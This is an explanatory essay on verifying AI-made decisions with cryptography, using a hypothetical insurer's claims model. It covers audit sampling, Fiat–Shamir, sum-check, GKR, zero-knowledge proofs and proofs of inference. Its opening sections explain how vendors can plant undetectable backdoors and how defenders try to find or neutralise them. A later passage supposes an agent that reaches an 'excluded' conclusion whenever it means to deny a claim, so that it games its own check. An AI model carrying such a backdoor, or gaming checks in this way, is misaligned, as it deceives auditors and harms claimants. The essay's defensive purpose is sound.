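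A dishonest developer can make a breach so rare that no realistic sample will find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from an outside company. The company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's decision when the input contains a secret signal, called a trigger. It can then sell applicants a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate. In the detection formula, *p* is so close to zero that even a billion random checks would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

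Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results about such backdoors under standard cryptographic assumptions. If the auditor can only send the model inputs and see its outputs, a developer can plant a backdoor in any model. The trigger works like a digital signature, and without the secret key nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For certain simpler kinds of network, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The developer runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to a class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor tell an altered model from a clean one.

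If the insurer bought its model from a vendor, it may therefore commit to a backdoored model without knowing it, and every proof that the committed model made the decision will still be valid. One remedy is to extend the logic of the challenge to training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers for training, or that several independent servers generate them jointly, and that the developer then prove it trained the model with them. They point out that this suits a developer who only provides computing power, but that one hired for its expertise is much harder to check. The forged datasets of Luck and colleagues illustrate the difficulty, since a developer that chooses the training data can do plenty of damage even if the random numbers are fair.

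Another approach, described in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), is to neutralise backdoors without finding them. For example, suppose a program adds numbers that wrap round, as on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a minority of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and for *y* − *u*, and has it add the two results. The program never receives the original pair, so an error planted there has no effect. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes mistakes very unlikely. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but it works only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as lying close to a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has shown that decisions about leaking kitchens follow such a pattern.

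An auditor may also do better when given a suspicious input to check. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The defender can see all the weights. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, because an attacker who could choose both the original model and the trigger could make the cases with and without a trigger look identical. The defender's basic strategy is to learn from the model's behaviour on other inputs what its answer should be, then compare that with its actual answer. A rare trigger helps the defender because it leaves more of the model's other behaviour intact to learn from.

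With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins this game if the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs relative to the complexity of the kind of model. With realistic computing power, whether the defender can win depends on the kind of model. Decision trees of reasonable size are easy to defend when inputs are uniformly random, but Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size. A large neural network is probably closer to a general program than to a small decision tree.

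The newest reply concerns backdoors that outsiders plant by slipping mislabelled examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the training process and learn the same trigger condition. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the secret conditions that the attacker could install, and when a condition was too hard to reconstruct, the attack failed as well. This should reassure an insurer worried about poisoned data, but it doesn't help against a developer who alters the weights directly or controls the randomness of training. It also assumes that somebody has already collected examples of the trigger.

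The insurer's records may contain claims that used the backdoor, because its owner gains nothing until somebody uses it, and each use leaves a claim in the committed log. If five of a month's 10,000 claims used it, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 14 per cent of the time. The regulator would still have to notice that the claim had no merit. If changing a few irrelevant digits then reversed the decision, the regulator would have strong evidence of a trigger.

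### Who picks the random numbers

The simplest way to get an unpredictable challenge is for the regulator to draw its 300 claims on its own computer after the insurer publishes its commitment. The insurer and its customers then have to trust that the draw was fair. A regulator with a grudge could pick the claims most likely to embarrass the insurer, and a corrupt one could give the insurer the list in advance.

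A public source of randomness removes much of this suspicion. The two sides agree beforehand on a particular event that will happen after the commitment, such as the draw of numbered balls that Kroll and colleagues propose for the visa lottery. They hash the result together with the insurer's commitment and use the output to select the claims. Anyone can repeat the calculation. The two sides have to name the event in advance because a regulator who could use either Tuesday's draw or Wednesday's could choose between two samples.

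The two sides can also produce the random number together. The regulator commits to a secret number, the insurer publishes its commitment to its records and a number of its own, and the regulator then opens its commitment, revealing its number. The sum of the two numbers, wrapped round at a fixed limit, selects the claims. Neither side controls the result, because each fixed its own number before learning the other's. But the regulator learns the result first and could refuse to open its commitment if it dislikes the selection, so the rules must treat a refusal as misconduct.

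All of these methods require the insurer to wait for something outside its control. Waiting is a minor inconvenience in a monthly audit, but it's impractical if the insurer wants to give each of 10,000 decisions a proof that any customer can check years later.

### Letting the prover compute the challenge

The Fiat–Shamir method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, removes the need for a live verifier. The prover hashes its commitment and uses the output as the challenge. Nobody can predict a good hash function's output without computing it, so the prover has to settle on a commitment before it can learn the challenge. Anyone can later recompute the hash and confirm that the prover answered the right challenge.

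Fiat–Shamir is weak when the check covers only a small sample. The insurer can change one nonce in its records, which changes the published root and produces a new selection of 300 claims. If breaches affect 1 per cent of claims, about one selection in 20 misses them all, so the insurer needs about 20 tries on average, and each takes a fraction of a second. An audit that is 95 per cent reliable with a live regulator is therefore worthless under Fiat–Shamir. The sample should be large enough that even an insurer that makes a trillion tries has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, which would mean checking about 3,400 of the 10,000 claims instead of 300.

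Cryptographers usually apply Fiat–Shamir to proofs in which a single attempt to cheat has a negligible chance of succeeding. Most SNARKs, which are short, quickly checked proofs that a computation ran correctly, depend on it. Mistakes are "notoriously easy" to make, according to *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), an Internet-Draft still in progress. The draft specifies exactly what the prover must hash, including the statement it is proving, an identifier for the application, and its messages so far. If an insurer's software left the statement out of the hash, the insurer could change what it claimed to prove without changing the challenge.

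Even when the implementation is correct, the usual security proof assumes that the hash function is truly random, and that the parties can consult it but nobody can write it down as a program. A real hash function is a short program, and in 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how a dishonest prover can exploit this to prove false statements. Their attack applies to proof systems built on GKR, a widely used method for proving that a program produced a given output.

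Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, use a deliberately flawed toy protocol to explain this. A prover supplies a program and claims that it gives a certain output. The verifier accepts if the program gives that output or if it outputs the verifier's random challenge. This loophole is harmless with a live verifier, because the prover fixes the program before the verifier picks the challenge, so the program could match it only by luck. Under Fiat–Shamir, the challenge is a hash, so the prover can write a program that computes the same hash and outputs it. Real proof systems don't have this loophole, but they do have a few challenges that would let a false claim pass, and a prover who chooses the program may be able to design it so that the hash is one of them.

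An insurer proving statements about its own model also chooses the program, at least in part. Specialists disagree about how much the attack matters in practice. Arnon and Yogev call it particularly alarming because some blockchain networks rely on proof systems of the affected type. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security), called the result exciting in theory but did not expect practical attacks, since the circumstances it requires are "still highly contrived". A regulator that can send its own challenge avoids this particular attack.

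One proposed fix is to accept proofs only about programs too limited to compute the hash. Arnon and Yogev consider this highly impractical, because hash functions are designed to be simple and fast, while proof systems have to handle large, complex programs. They instead make the challenge take more computation. The prover hashes its first message to get a puzzle, solves the puzzle, and hashes the message together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more computation than the program being proved can perform, so the program cannot work out its own challenge. The prover sends the solution with the proof, and the verifier can check the solution quickly.

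Arnon and Yogev prove that their version is secure in an idealised model where the program, too, can consult the random function. Ordinary Fiat–Shamir fails in this model. The proof covers three-message protocols, and they leave longer ones to later work. They also acknowledge that an attacker might exploit a weakness in a real hash function that their model doesn't capture.

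## How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

A random sample gives the regulator almost no evidence about one particular customer's claim. The regulator could check that claim by rerunning the committed model on the committed input, but it may lack the computers, and the insurer may refuse to hand over the weights. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have developed ways for the insurer to do the heavy computation while the regulator checks the result with a few random questions.

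### Proofs that need questions

A traditional mathematical proof is a text that a reader checks line by line. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed a broader definition that lets the reader ask questions and toss coins. They compared a traditional proof to one written in a book, and an interactive proof to one that a lecturer explains in class. The proof in a book is harder to write because its author has to answer every possible question in advance.

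In an interactive proof, the prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has only a modest amount. The verifier has a small probability of reaching the wrong verdict. It doesn't have to trust the prover or know how the prover works, but it relies on its own coin tosses being random.

Their first example concerns square numbers. If whole numbers wrap round at 7, then 7 counts as 0 and 9 as 2. The squares of 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 4 and 2, and the squares of 4, 5 and 6 are the same three numbers, so 3 is not a square. A prover tries to convince a verifier that can't work this out for itself. The verifier secretly picks a random number *r* from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. It sends *r*² if the coin lands heads and 3*r*² if it lands tails, and the prover has to name the toss. Since 3 is not a square, 3*r*² never is either, so a prover that can recognise squares always gets the toss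 right. If 3 were a square, both kinds of message would be random squares and the prover could only guess. Its chance of guessing 20 tosses in a row correctly would be about one in a million.

Anyone can work out by hand which numbers are squares modulo 7. Researchers have published no efficient method for doing this when the modulus is hundreds of digits long and its factors are secret. The verifier's part of the conversation is still easy, so the verifier ends up convinced of something it could not have worked out alone.

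All of this depends on the verifier being unpredictable. A prover that knew the coin tosses could pass the test for any number, square or not. If a prover can predict every question in an interactive proof, it can write out the whole conversation beforehand, so the verifier gains nothing from asking questions that it couldn't get from reading a written proof.

### The sum-check protocol by hand

The sum-check protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of 0s and 1s as inputs. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised it, and many later systems rely on it. ZKProof (2020), a group that works on proof standards, recommends it as the only "hammer" needed to design efficient interactive proofs.

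A small case fits on a page. Let the numbers wrap round at 97, so that 98 counts as 1. Because 97 is prime, the usual rules of algebra still hold, and two different straight lines meet in at most one point. Take

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *xy* + 3*y*.

Its values at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are 0, 2, 3 and 6, and the prover correctly claims that they add up to 11.

In round one, the prover keeps *x* as a variable and adds up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. It gets 2*x* + (3*x* + 3) and sends the line 5*x* + 3. The verifier evaluates this line at 0 and 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, so this first check passes. It then draws a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and evaluates the line there, which gives 53. The prover now has to show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 53, a claim with one fewer variable.

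In round two, the prover sends *g*(10, *y*) = 13*y* + 20. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 20 + 33 = 53. It then draws another random number, say 5, and evaluates the prover's polynomial there to get 13 · 5 + 20 = 85. No sum is left, so the verifier computes *g*(10, 5) = 20 + 50 + 15 = 85 itself and accepts because the two values match.

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 12. It can't send the true line, 5*x* + 3, because the verifier would add its values at 0 and 1 and get 11. It has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 6*x* + 3. This line meets the true one only at *x* = 0. If the verifier draws 0, the prover gets away with the lie, because both lines give 3 there and it can answer truthfully from then on. Any other draw leaves the prover with a new false claim to defend. If the verifier draws 10, the prover's line gives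 63, while the true total is 53. The prover might next send 23*y* + 20, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 63. At *y* = 5 this gives 135, which wraps round to 38. The verifier computes *g*(10, 5) = 85 and rejects the claim.

The liar can choose where its line meets the true one, but only before the verifier draws. If it had known the first draw would be 10, it could have sent 56*x* + 75. The values at 0 and 1 are 75 and 131, which add up to 206, or 12 after wrapping round. At 10 its value is 635, which wraps round to the true value of 53. An insurer that sees the regulator's test claims before committing to a model has the same advantage.

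With honest random draws, the liar escapes in each round with a probability of at most 1 in 97, so over two rounds its chance is at most 2 in 97, or about 2 per cent. In general, two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If *g* has *m* variables, each with degree at most *d*, and the numbers wrap round at a prime *p*, a false claim survives with probability at most

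*md*/*p*.

A regulator could hardly accept a 2 per cent chance that a false proof passes when the insurer can try again every day. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) reports that practical systems often use number systems with between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ elements, each stored in 16 to 32 bytes. With 40 variables of degree 3, the chance that a false proof passes is then below 1 in 10³⁶.

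Adding up the four numbers directly would have been quicker. But with 40 variables the sum has about 1.1 trillion terms, while the verifier reads only 40 short polynomials and evaluates *g* at one point. It can't skip that evaluation, because no other check compares the prover's messages with the real *g*. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) have a similar example modulo 7, in which a cheating prover also passes every check except the last.

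### Checking a circuit layer by layer

An insurer's claim that a program's output was "deny" doesn't look much like a claim about a sum, but any computation of fixed length can be written as a circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers, arranged in layers from input to output. Early interactive proofs could handle such computations in theory, but even an honest prover, which researchers often called Merlin, needed impossible amounts of computing power. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a paper first presented in 2008, gave a protocol for "muggles", the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. Its honest prover does at most polynomially more work than running the computation takes. Cryptographers call the protocol GKR, after the three surnames.

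MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) begins with a simpler method that fails. The verifier asks the prover for the two values that feed the output gate and checks that they produce the claimed output. If the output is false, at least one of those values must be false. The verifier picks one at random, asks for the two values that feed it, and continues down to the input, which it knows. It is sure to catch the lie only if it picks a false value at every layer. If only one of the two values is false each time, the chance of doing that over 20 layers is about one in a million.

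GKR improves these odds by spreading each lie across many points. The prover encodes all the values in a layer as one polynomial. If a layer has two gates with values 3 and 8, the polynomial is the line through 3 at *x* = 0 and 8 at *x* = 1, which is 5*x* + 3 again. If the prover changes the 8 to a 9, the line becomes 6*x* + 3, which differs from the original at 96 of the 97 points. A layer with a million gates needs a polynomial with more variables, but a single false value still changes it almost everywhere if the number system is large enough. The verifier can therefore check one random point instead of guessing which gate is wrong.

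The value of a layer's polynomial at any point is a weighted sum over the layer's gates, and each gate's value is the sum or product of two values from the layer before it. The prover and verifier can therefore use the sum-check protocol to check a claim about the polynomial's value at one point. The last step of sum-check requires the values of the previous layer's polynomial at two points, which the prover supplies as new claims. A short extra exchange reduces these two claims to one, and the process repeats for that layer. At the input layer, the verifier checks the remaining claim by computing the value itself.

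Apart from reading the input, the verifier does work that grows with the number of layers and only with the logarithm of the number of gates. The prover sends about three numbers in each sum-check round. For a circuit with a million gates in 20 layers, it sends a few thousand numbers in total, or tens of kilobytes.

The verifier also needs to know how the gates connect, but it has no time to read a wiring diagram as large as the computation. The protocol therefore assumes that the circuit is regular enough to have a short description, according to lecture notes from Georgetown. For an irregular circuit, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum let the verifier process the wiring in advance. This takes about as long as the computation, but the verifier can do it before it knows the input.

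The last step is the more serious difficulty for an insurer. The verifier has to evaluate the input layer on its own, and if the program is a language model, the input includes the secret weights.

### Committing to a long proof

The standard example of commit-then-challenge in cryptography comes from Kilian (1992), *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*. It relies on a probabilistically checkable proof, which is a very long proof written in a redundant format. An honest proof of a true statement passes every spot check, while anything the prover writes down to support a false statement has a good chance of failing a spot check of a few random entries.

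One can produce such a text from GKR by writing out the prover's answer to every question the verifier might ask. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that the length stays manageable because the GKR prover needs no memory of the earlier conversation, so the text doesn't need a separate answer for every possible history.

An ordinary execution trace, the record of a computation's intermediate values, lacks this redundancy. If one step in a billion is wrong, a few hundred random checks will almost certainly miss it. The special format turns one wrong step into errors throughout the text, so a small sample can find one.

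But the text is longer than the computation, so the verifier can't read or store all of it. If the prover keeps the text and simply answers questions about it, it can make up each answer to suit the question. Kilian's solution was to have the prover commit to the whole text before the questions arrive:

1. The verifier chooses a hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover writes the long proof, builds a Merkle tree over its entries and sends the root.
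3. The verifier sends random numbers, which determine the entries it will check.
4. The prover opens those entries, each with its path to the root.
5. The verifier checks the paths, then checks that the entries fit together as the format requires.

According to lecture notes from Stanford, step 1 is there because a prover that knew the hash function long beforehand might have a collision already built into its software.

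The verifier needs to read only a tiny fraction of the long proof. Suppose the proof has 2⁴⁰ entries, about a trillion, and each spot check reads five of them and misses a false proof half the time. The chance that 40 checks all miss a false proof is about one in a trillion. Together they read 200 entries, and each entry comes with a path of 40 hashes at 32 bytes each, so the verifier receives about 256 kilobytes.

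Kilian's protocol is technically an argument rather than a proof, because a liar with unlimited computing power could search for hash collisions and open the same entry in two ways. The sum-check protocol defeats even such a liar. Thaler explains that arguments can allow convincing "proofs" of false statements, provided that finding one would take exorbitant computation.

The exact security of Kilian's protocol is still partly unsettled after more than 30 years. *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) proves that a cheat's chance of success is at most the chance that the spot checks miss, plus the chance of breaking the commitment, plus a small margin. The proof works by hypothetically restarting the cheating prover many times with different challenges to piece together the text it committed to. If the prover ever opens one entry in two ways,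 it has produced a hash collision. The restarts weaken the guarantee. For the same trillion entries, a 256-bit hash and a cheat that can carry out 2⁶⁰ steps of computation, the formula limits the cheat's extra chance of success only to about 1 in 400,000, ignoring constant factors. An analysis that treats the hash function as perfectly random puts it below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The gap comes from the method of proof, and no known attack exploits it.

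### Short proofs that anyone can check

Silvio Micali used the Fiat–Shamir method to remove the live verifier from Kilian's protocol, so the prover can put the whole proof in one file for anyone to check. Modern SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge) descend from this idea.

The words "of knowledge" matter to the insurer's customers because the statement "There is a model that matches the published commitment and denies this claim" is almost certainly true whatever the insurer did. There are vastly more possible files than 256-bit hashes, so among all the files that match the commitment, some would deny the claim and some would pay it. The insurer therefore has to prove that it *has* a matching model that denies the claim. Since it can't feasibly find a second file with the same hash, this must be the model it committed to.

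Most current designs combine two parts, as Computer Architecture Today's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* explains. One part turns the claim that a program ran correctly into a claim about polynomials, often using the sum-check protocol. The other is a polynomial commitment, which works like the file commitments described earlier, except that the prover can give the polynomial's value at one chosen point and prove it correct without revealing the rest of the polynomial. This fills the gap in GKR. The insurer commits to its weights as a polynomial, and when the protocol needs that polynomial's value at a random point, the insurer supplies the value and a proof that it is correct.

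The smallest proofs are only 192 bytes. Some designs with proofs this small need a set-up in which somebody generates secret numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept the numbers could prove false statements, so the insurer shouldn't run the set-up. A family of proof systems called STARKs doesn't need this secret set-up. STARKs rely on hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers, but their proofs can run to several megabytes.

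Producing a proof takes far more work than checking one. Computer Architecture Today estimates that proving a computation takes 100,000 to a million times as much work as running it, so a program that runs for one second would need between one and twelve days of proving on similar hardware. *Spain*, by DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, gives the same range for the state of the art, including systems already in use. It presents a system for calculations with fractions and decimals, which ordinary proof systems handle badly, and aims to keep the factor under 1,000. At that rate, proving the one-second program would take up to 17 minutes.

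### Proving without revealing

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also asked how much a verifier learns from a proof beyond the fact that the statement is true. They give the example of a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If she could make up the whole conversation at home, with each possible answer coming up as often as it would on the real call, the call would tell her nothing new. Similarly, a proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier, given only that the statement is true, could produce a convincing imitation of its conversation with the prover by itself.

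The example with squares nearly meets this standard. A verifier that follows the rules already knows how its coin landed, so the prover's correct answers give it no new information. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the journal version, describes a cheating verifier that sends the number 42 instead of a number built by the rules. The prover's answer then reveals whether 42 is a square, which the verifier may have had no way to compute. The paper's remedy is a longer protocol in which the verifier first shows that it built its numbers properly. An insurer faces a similar risk if a customer or competitor can pose as a verifier and choose questions that extract the pricing model.

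Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement with a reasonably short certificate that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof. "The committed model denies this claim" is such a statement, and its certificate is the weights and the nonce. Without this result, the insurer might have had to hand over both to prove the statement.

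The sum-check protocol is not zero-knowledge by itself. Messages such as the line 5*x* + 3 reveal information about *g*, and therefore about the insurer's weights if *g* encodes them. To mask the messages, the prover can first commit to a random polynomial *h* and state its total. The verifier then picks a random multiplier *ρ*, and the two run the protocol on *g* + *ρh*. The randomness of *h* hides *g* in each round, and because the verifier picks *ρ* after the commitment, the prover can't design *h* to cancel out a lie about *g*.

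A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves, but many statements together can reveal a lot. A regulator that asks for proofs of what the model would decide on 10,000 altered claims receives 10,000 of the model's decisions, and could use them to train a fair imitation of the model. An insurer that wants to keep its rule secret would therefore still need a limit on the number of questions or a promise of confidentiality.

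### Two provers who disagree

The verifier does not need most of this machinery if two parties have run the same computation and at least one of them is honest. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum called this arrangement refereed delegation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies it to neural networks.

Suppose an insurer says its program denied a claim, and an independent laboratory with a copy of the program says the program paid it. The program takes 1,048,576 steps. Each side hashes the complete state of the computer after every step and commits to the list of hashes. The two sides agree about the state at the start and disagree about the state at the end, so there must be a step where they agree about the state before it and disagree about the state after it.

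The regulator, as referee, asks both sides for their hash after step 524,288, the halfway point. If the hashes match, the disagreement begins in the second half; if they differ, it begins in the first. The referee then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so 20 rounds reduce the 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps to a single step where the two sides agree on the state before it but not after. They open the few values that step uses, and the referee carries out the step, which may be a single multiplication, to see who is wrong. Doubling the length of the program adds only one round.

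An honest prover always wins such a dispute. But if both provers tell the same lie, no dispute arises and the referee accepts it. If they tell different lies, the referee will catch at least one but may accept the other. The second prover therefore has to be independent of the first, which is hard to arrange when the program is secret. A laboratory that depends on the insurer for its fees is a poor choice. A rival insurer would have a strong incentive to find errors, but the insurer would be especially unwilling to give a rival its weights.

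Some systems built on the Ethereum blockchain, including Arbitrum and Optimism, use a version of this method. Somebody posts a result, and others can dispute it. Proposals for debates between AI models rely on the related idea that a weak judge can settle a long dispute by looking at one small part of it.

The referee also needs any two honest runs of the same computation to match exactly. Computers with different chips may round the same calculation slightly differently, so two honest provers could disagree at some step, and the referee would rule against one of them only because their hardware differed.

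### The claim has to be a computation

Every method in this section starts from a program or formula that both sides have agreed on. Anchuri and colleagues note that any protocol of this kind requires the prover and verifier to agree on the "ground truth" of what function the prover is computing. DeStefano and colleagues write of an "agreed computation", which somebody has to translate into equations. DeStefano and colleagues also distinguish between proving that a program ran and proving that it does what it should. If a programmer at the insurer accidentally lists hail as an excluded cause of damage, a SNARK can prove that the faulty program ran exactly as written on every hail claim.

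Part of the insurer's rule, "deny only when the damage is excluded", translates very neatly. For each claim, let *D* be 1 if the agent denied it and 0 if it paid, and let *E* be 1 if the damage is excluded and 0 if it isn't. The product *D*(1 − *E*) is 1 when the agent denied a claim for damage that is not excluded, and 0 in every other case. The number of breaches in a month is therefore

Σ *D*(1 − *E*),

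added up over all 10,000 claims, and the insurer has to prove that this total is 0. That is a job for the sum-check protocol. With blank records to fill the list up to 16,384, it takes 14 rounds, and unlike a sample of 300 claims it would expose even a single breach.

If the numbers wrapped round at 97, an insurer with exactly 97 breaches would have a total of 0 and pass, so the modulus must be larger than the number of claims. The insurer must also prove that every *D* and *E* is 0 or 1. Otherwise it could enter *E* = 2 for one denied claim, which would contribute −1 to the total and cancel out a breach elsewhere.

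The hard part is specifying where *E* comes from. If an employee types it into the file, the problem of false inputs returns, because an insurer that wants to deny a claim can mark the damage as excluded.

The insurer could instead calculate *E* by a fixed rule, for example that the policy excludes any leak that lasted more than 14 days. This rule is precise enough to prove, although comparing two numbers takes surprisingly many equations. The number systems in these proofs wrap round, so their numbers have no natural order. DeStefano and colleagues explain that a typical system has to break a number into its binary digits and check each one. Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes 33 equations. Somebody would still have to estimate how long the kitchen leaked, because the proof would only show whether that estimate is more than 14 days.

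Third, a committed language model could read the file and decide whether the damage is excluded. This is also a computation, so the insurer could in principle prove what the model concluded. But if the same model also decides the claim, the rule becomes "deny only when the agent has concluded that the damage is excluded", which an agent can satisfy by reaching that conclusion whenever it is about to deny.

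Even with a perfect value for *E*, the equation covers less than a customer might expect. An agent could deny every excluded claim from poorer districts and pay half of those from richer ones. It would never deny a claim for damage that isn't excluded, so *D*(1 − *E*) would always be 0 and the proof would be valid. The regulator could add a condition that changing the postcode must not change the decision. If *f* is the committed model, *x* is the claim and *x′* is the same claim with a different postcode, the condition is *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*), a precise statement about two runs of a program that the insurer can prove. But a cryptographer can't formalize "The agent denied the claim *because* the damage was excluded" until somebody decides which changes to the claim should have changed the decision and which should not.

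## Proving that a committed model produced an output

The customer with the wet kitchen can already check that her record is in the insurer's Merkle tree. She can't yet check that the committed model made the decision in that record. For that she needs a proof of inference, which is evidence that a particular committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. (Inference is the field's word for running a trained model.) If *c* is the published commitment, *x* the text the model received and *y* its answer, the insurer proves that it knows weights *W* and a nonce *r* such that

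Com(*W*, *r*) = *c* and *F*(*W*, *x*) = *y*.

Here *F* is the public procedure for running the model, including the architecture (how the layers fit together), the rounding rules and the rule for choosing each word. The input *x* is everything the model reads, including the insurer's instructions, the policy wording and the customer's form. The verifier normally needs all of *x* to check the proof. An insurer that wants to keep its instructions secret would have to prove a longer statement that includes its commitment to them.

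Such a proof is useful to auditors because their findings apply only to the version of the model they tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that proving which version is running received considerable attention at the workshop and appears feasible with current methods.

### From weights to a proof

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through dozens of layers. It then scores every possible next token. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which the model multiplies these lists by large tables of weights.

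The insurer commits to the weights once, typically with a polynomial commitment, and every later proof refers to that commitment. It also has to convert the model to whole numbers, because models normally use floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, while proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. Suppose a weight of 0.37 multiplies a value of 1.42. Scaled up by 100, they become 37 and 142, and their product is 5,254. That product is scaled up by 10,000 instead of 100, so the model divides it by 100 and rounds to 53, which stands for 0.53 instead of the exact answer, 0.5254.

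Rounding is awkward to prove because it isn't addition or multiplication. The insurer therefore supplies the rounded number and the remainder, and proves that 5,254 = 53 × 100 − 46 and that the remainder lies between −50 and 49. Without the limit on the remainder, the insurer could claim the rounded number was 60 and the remainder −746, and nudge the model towards the answer the insurer wanted.

The integer model differs slightly from the original, so the two may disagree when "pay" and "deny" have almost equal scores. An insurer that decides claims with the original and proves its decisions with the integer model will sometimes be unable to prove an honest decision, and a dishonest insurer can blame a missing proof on rounding. The simplest fix is to decide claims with the integer model too.

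Matrix multiplication is expensive to do but cheap to check. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published the basic trick in 1977. To check that *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks a random list of numbers *v*, multiplies it by *B* and then by *A*, and compares the result with *Cv*. For example, let

*A* = (1 2; 3 4), *B* = (5 6; 7 8) and *C* = (19 22; 43 50),

with a semicolon between rows. If *v* is (2, 5), then *Bv* is (40, 54), and multiplying that by *A* gives (148, 336), which equals *Cv*. If somebody had changed the 50 to 51, *Cv* would be (148, 341). With tables of 5,000 rows and columns, the ordinary way of multiplying takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million.

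The claimant can't check the multiplication herself because one of the tables contains the secret weights. Proof systems instead use a related check that takes random combinations of both rows and columns. This reduces the whole product to a single sum, which the sum-check protocol reduces to one value of the polynomial that encodes the committed weights. The insurer's extra work is small compared with the multiplication itself. This is partly why proving a neural network's output can take so much less computation, relative to running the network, than proving an ordinary program's output.

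Other steps, such as softmax, don't fit this pattern. Softmax turns a model's scores into proportions that add up to 1 by replacing each score *z* with *e*^*z* and dividing each result by their total. An exponential is not a polynomial, so designers use a lookup table. The insurer and the verifier agree on a list of possible inputs and their rounded exponentials, and the insurer proves that every pair it used is on the list.

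It can prove this for all the pairs at once. First it combines each pair into a single number, using a random multiplier from the verifier. Call the numbers it used *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the table entries *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and let *m*ⱼ be how often it used entry *t*ⱼ. Then

Σ 1/(*X* + *a*ᵢ) = Σ *m*ⱼ/(*X* + *t*ⱼ)

for every *X* that doesn't make a denominator zero. If the table holds 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the insurer used 2, 2 and 8, then at *X* = 1 the left side is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/9 and the right side is 2/3 + 1/9. If it had slipped in a 3, the left side would contain 1/(*X* + 3), and no set of counts could match that except at a handful of values of *X*. The insurer has to commit to the numbers and the counts before the verifier draws *X*, so this is a small commit-then-challenge protocol inside the larger one.

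Tables have to stay fairly small. A table covering every 32-bit input would need 4.3 billion entries. Because *e*^(*a*+*b*) = *e*^*a* × *e*^*b*, designers can split the input into two halves and use two tables of 65,536 entries each.

The proof must also show that the numbers leaving each layer are the ones that enter the next. Otherwise the insurer could run the first 20 layers on the kitchen claim, swap in the intermediate numbers from a claim it denied last year, and run the rest correctly. One way to show this is to prove each layer separately and have neighbouring proofs refer to the same commitment to the numbers passed between them. Another is recursion, in which one proof shows that the insurer has checked several others. The verifier then checks the finished proof against the model commitment, the input and the output, without running the model.

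### Fixing the randomness

The model in the kitchen claim example would deny the claim in one run out of ten. The insurer's software draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and chooses "pay" if *u* is below 0.9 and "deny" otherwise. If the insurer can pick *u* freely, it can prove only that *some* random number would have led the model to deny the claim. That proof is nearly worthless because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so, apart from rounding, any model could have produced any text.

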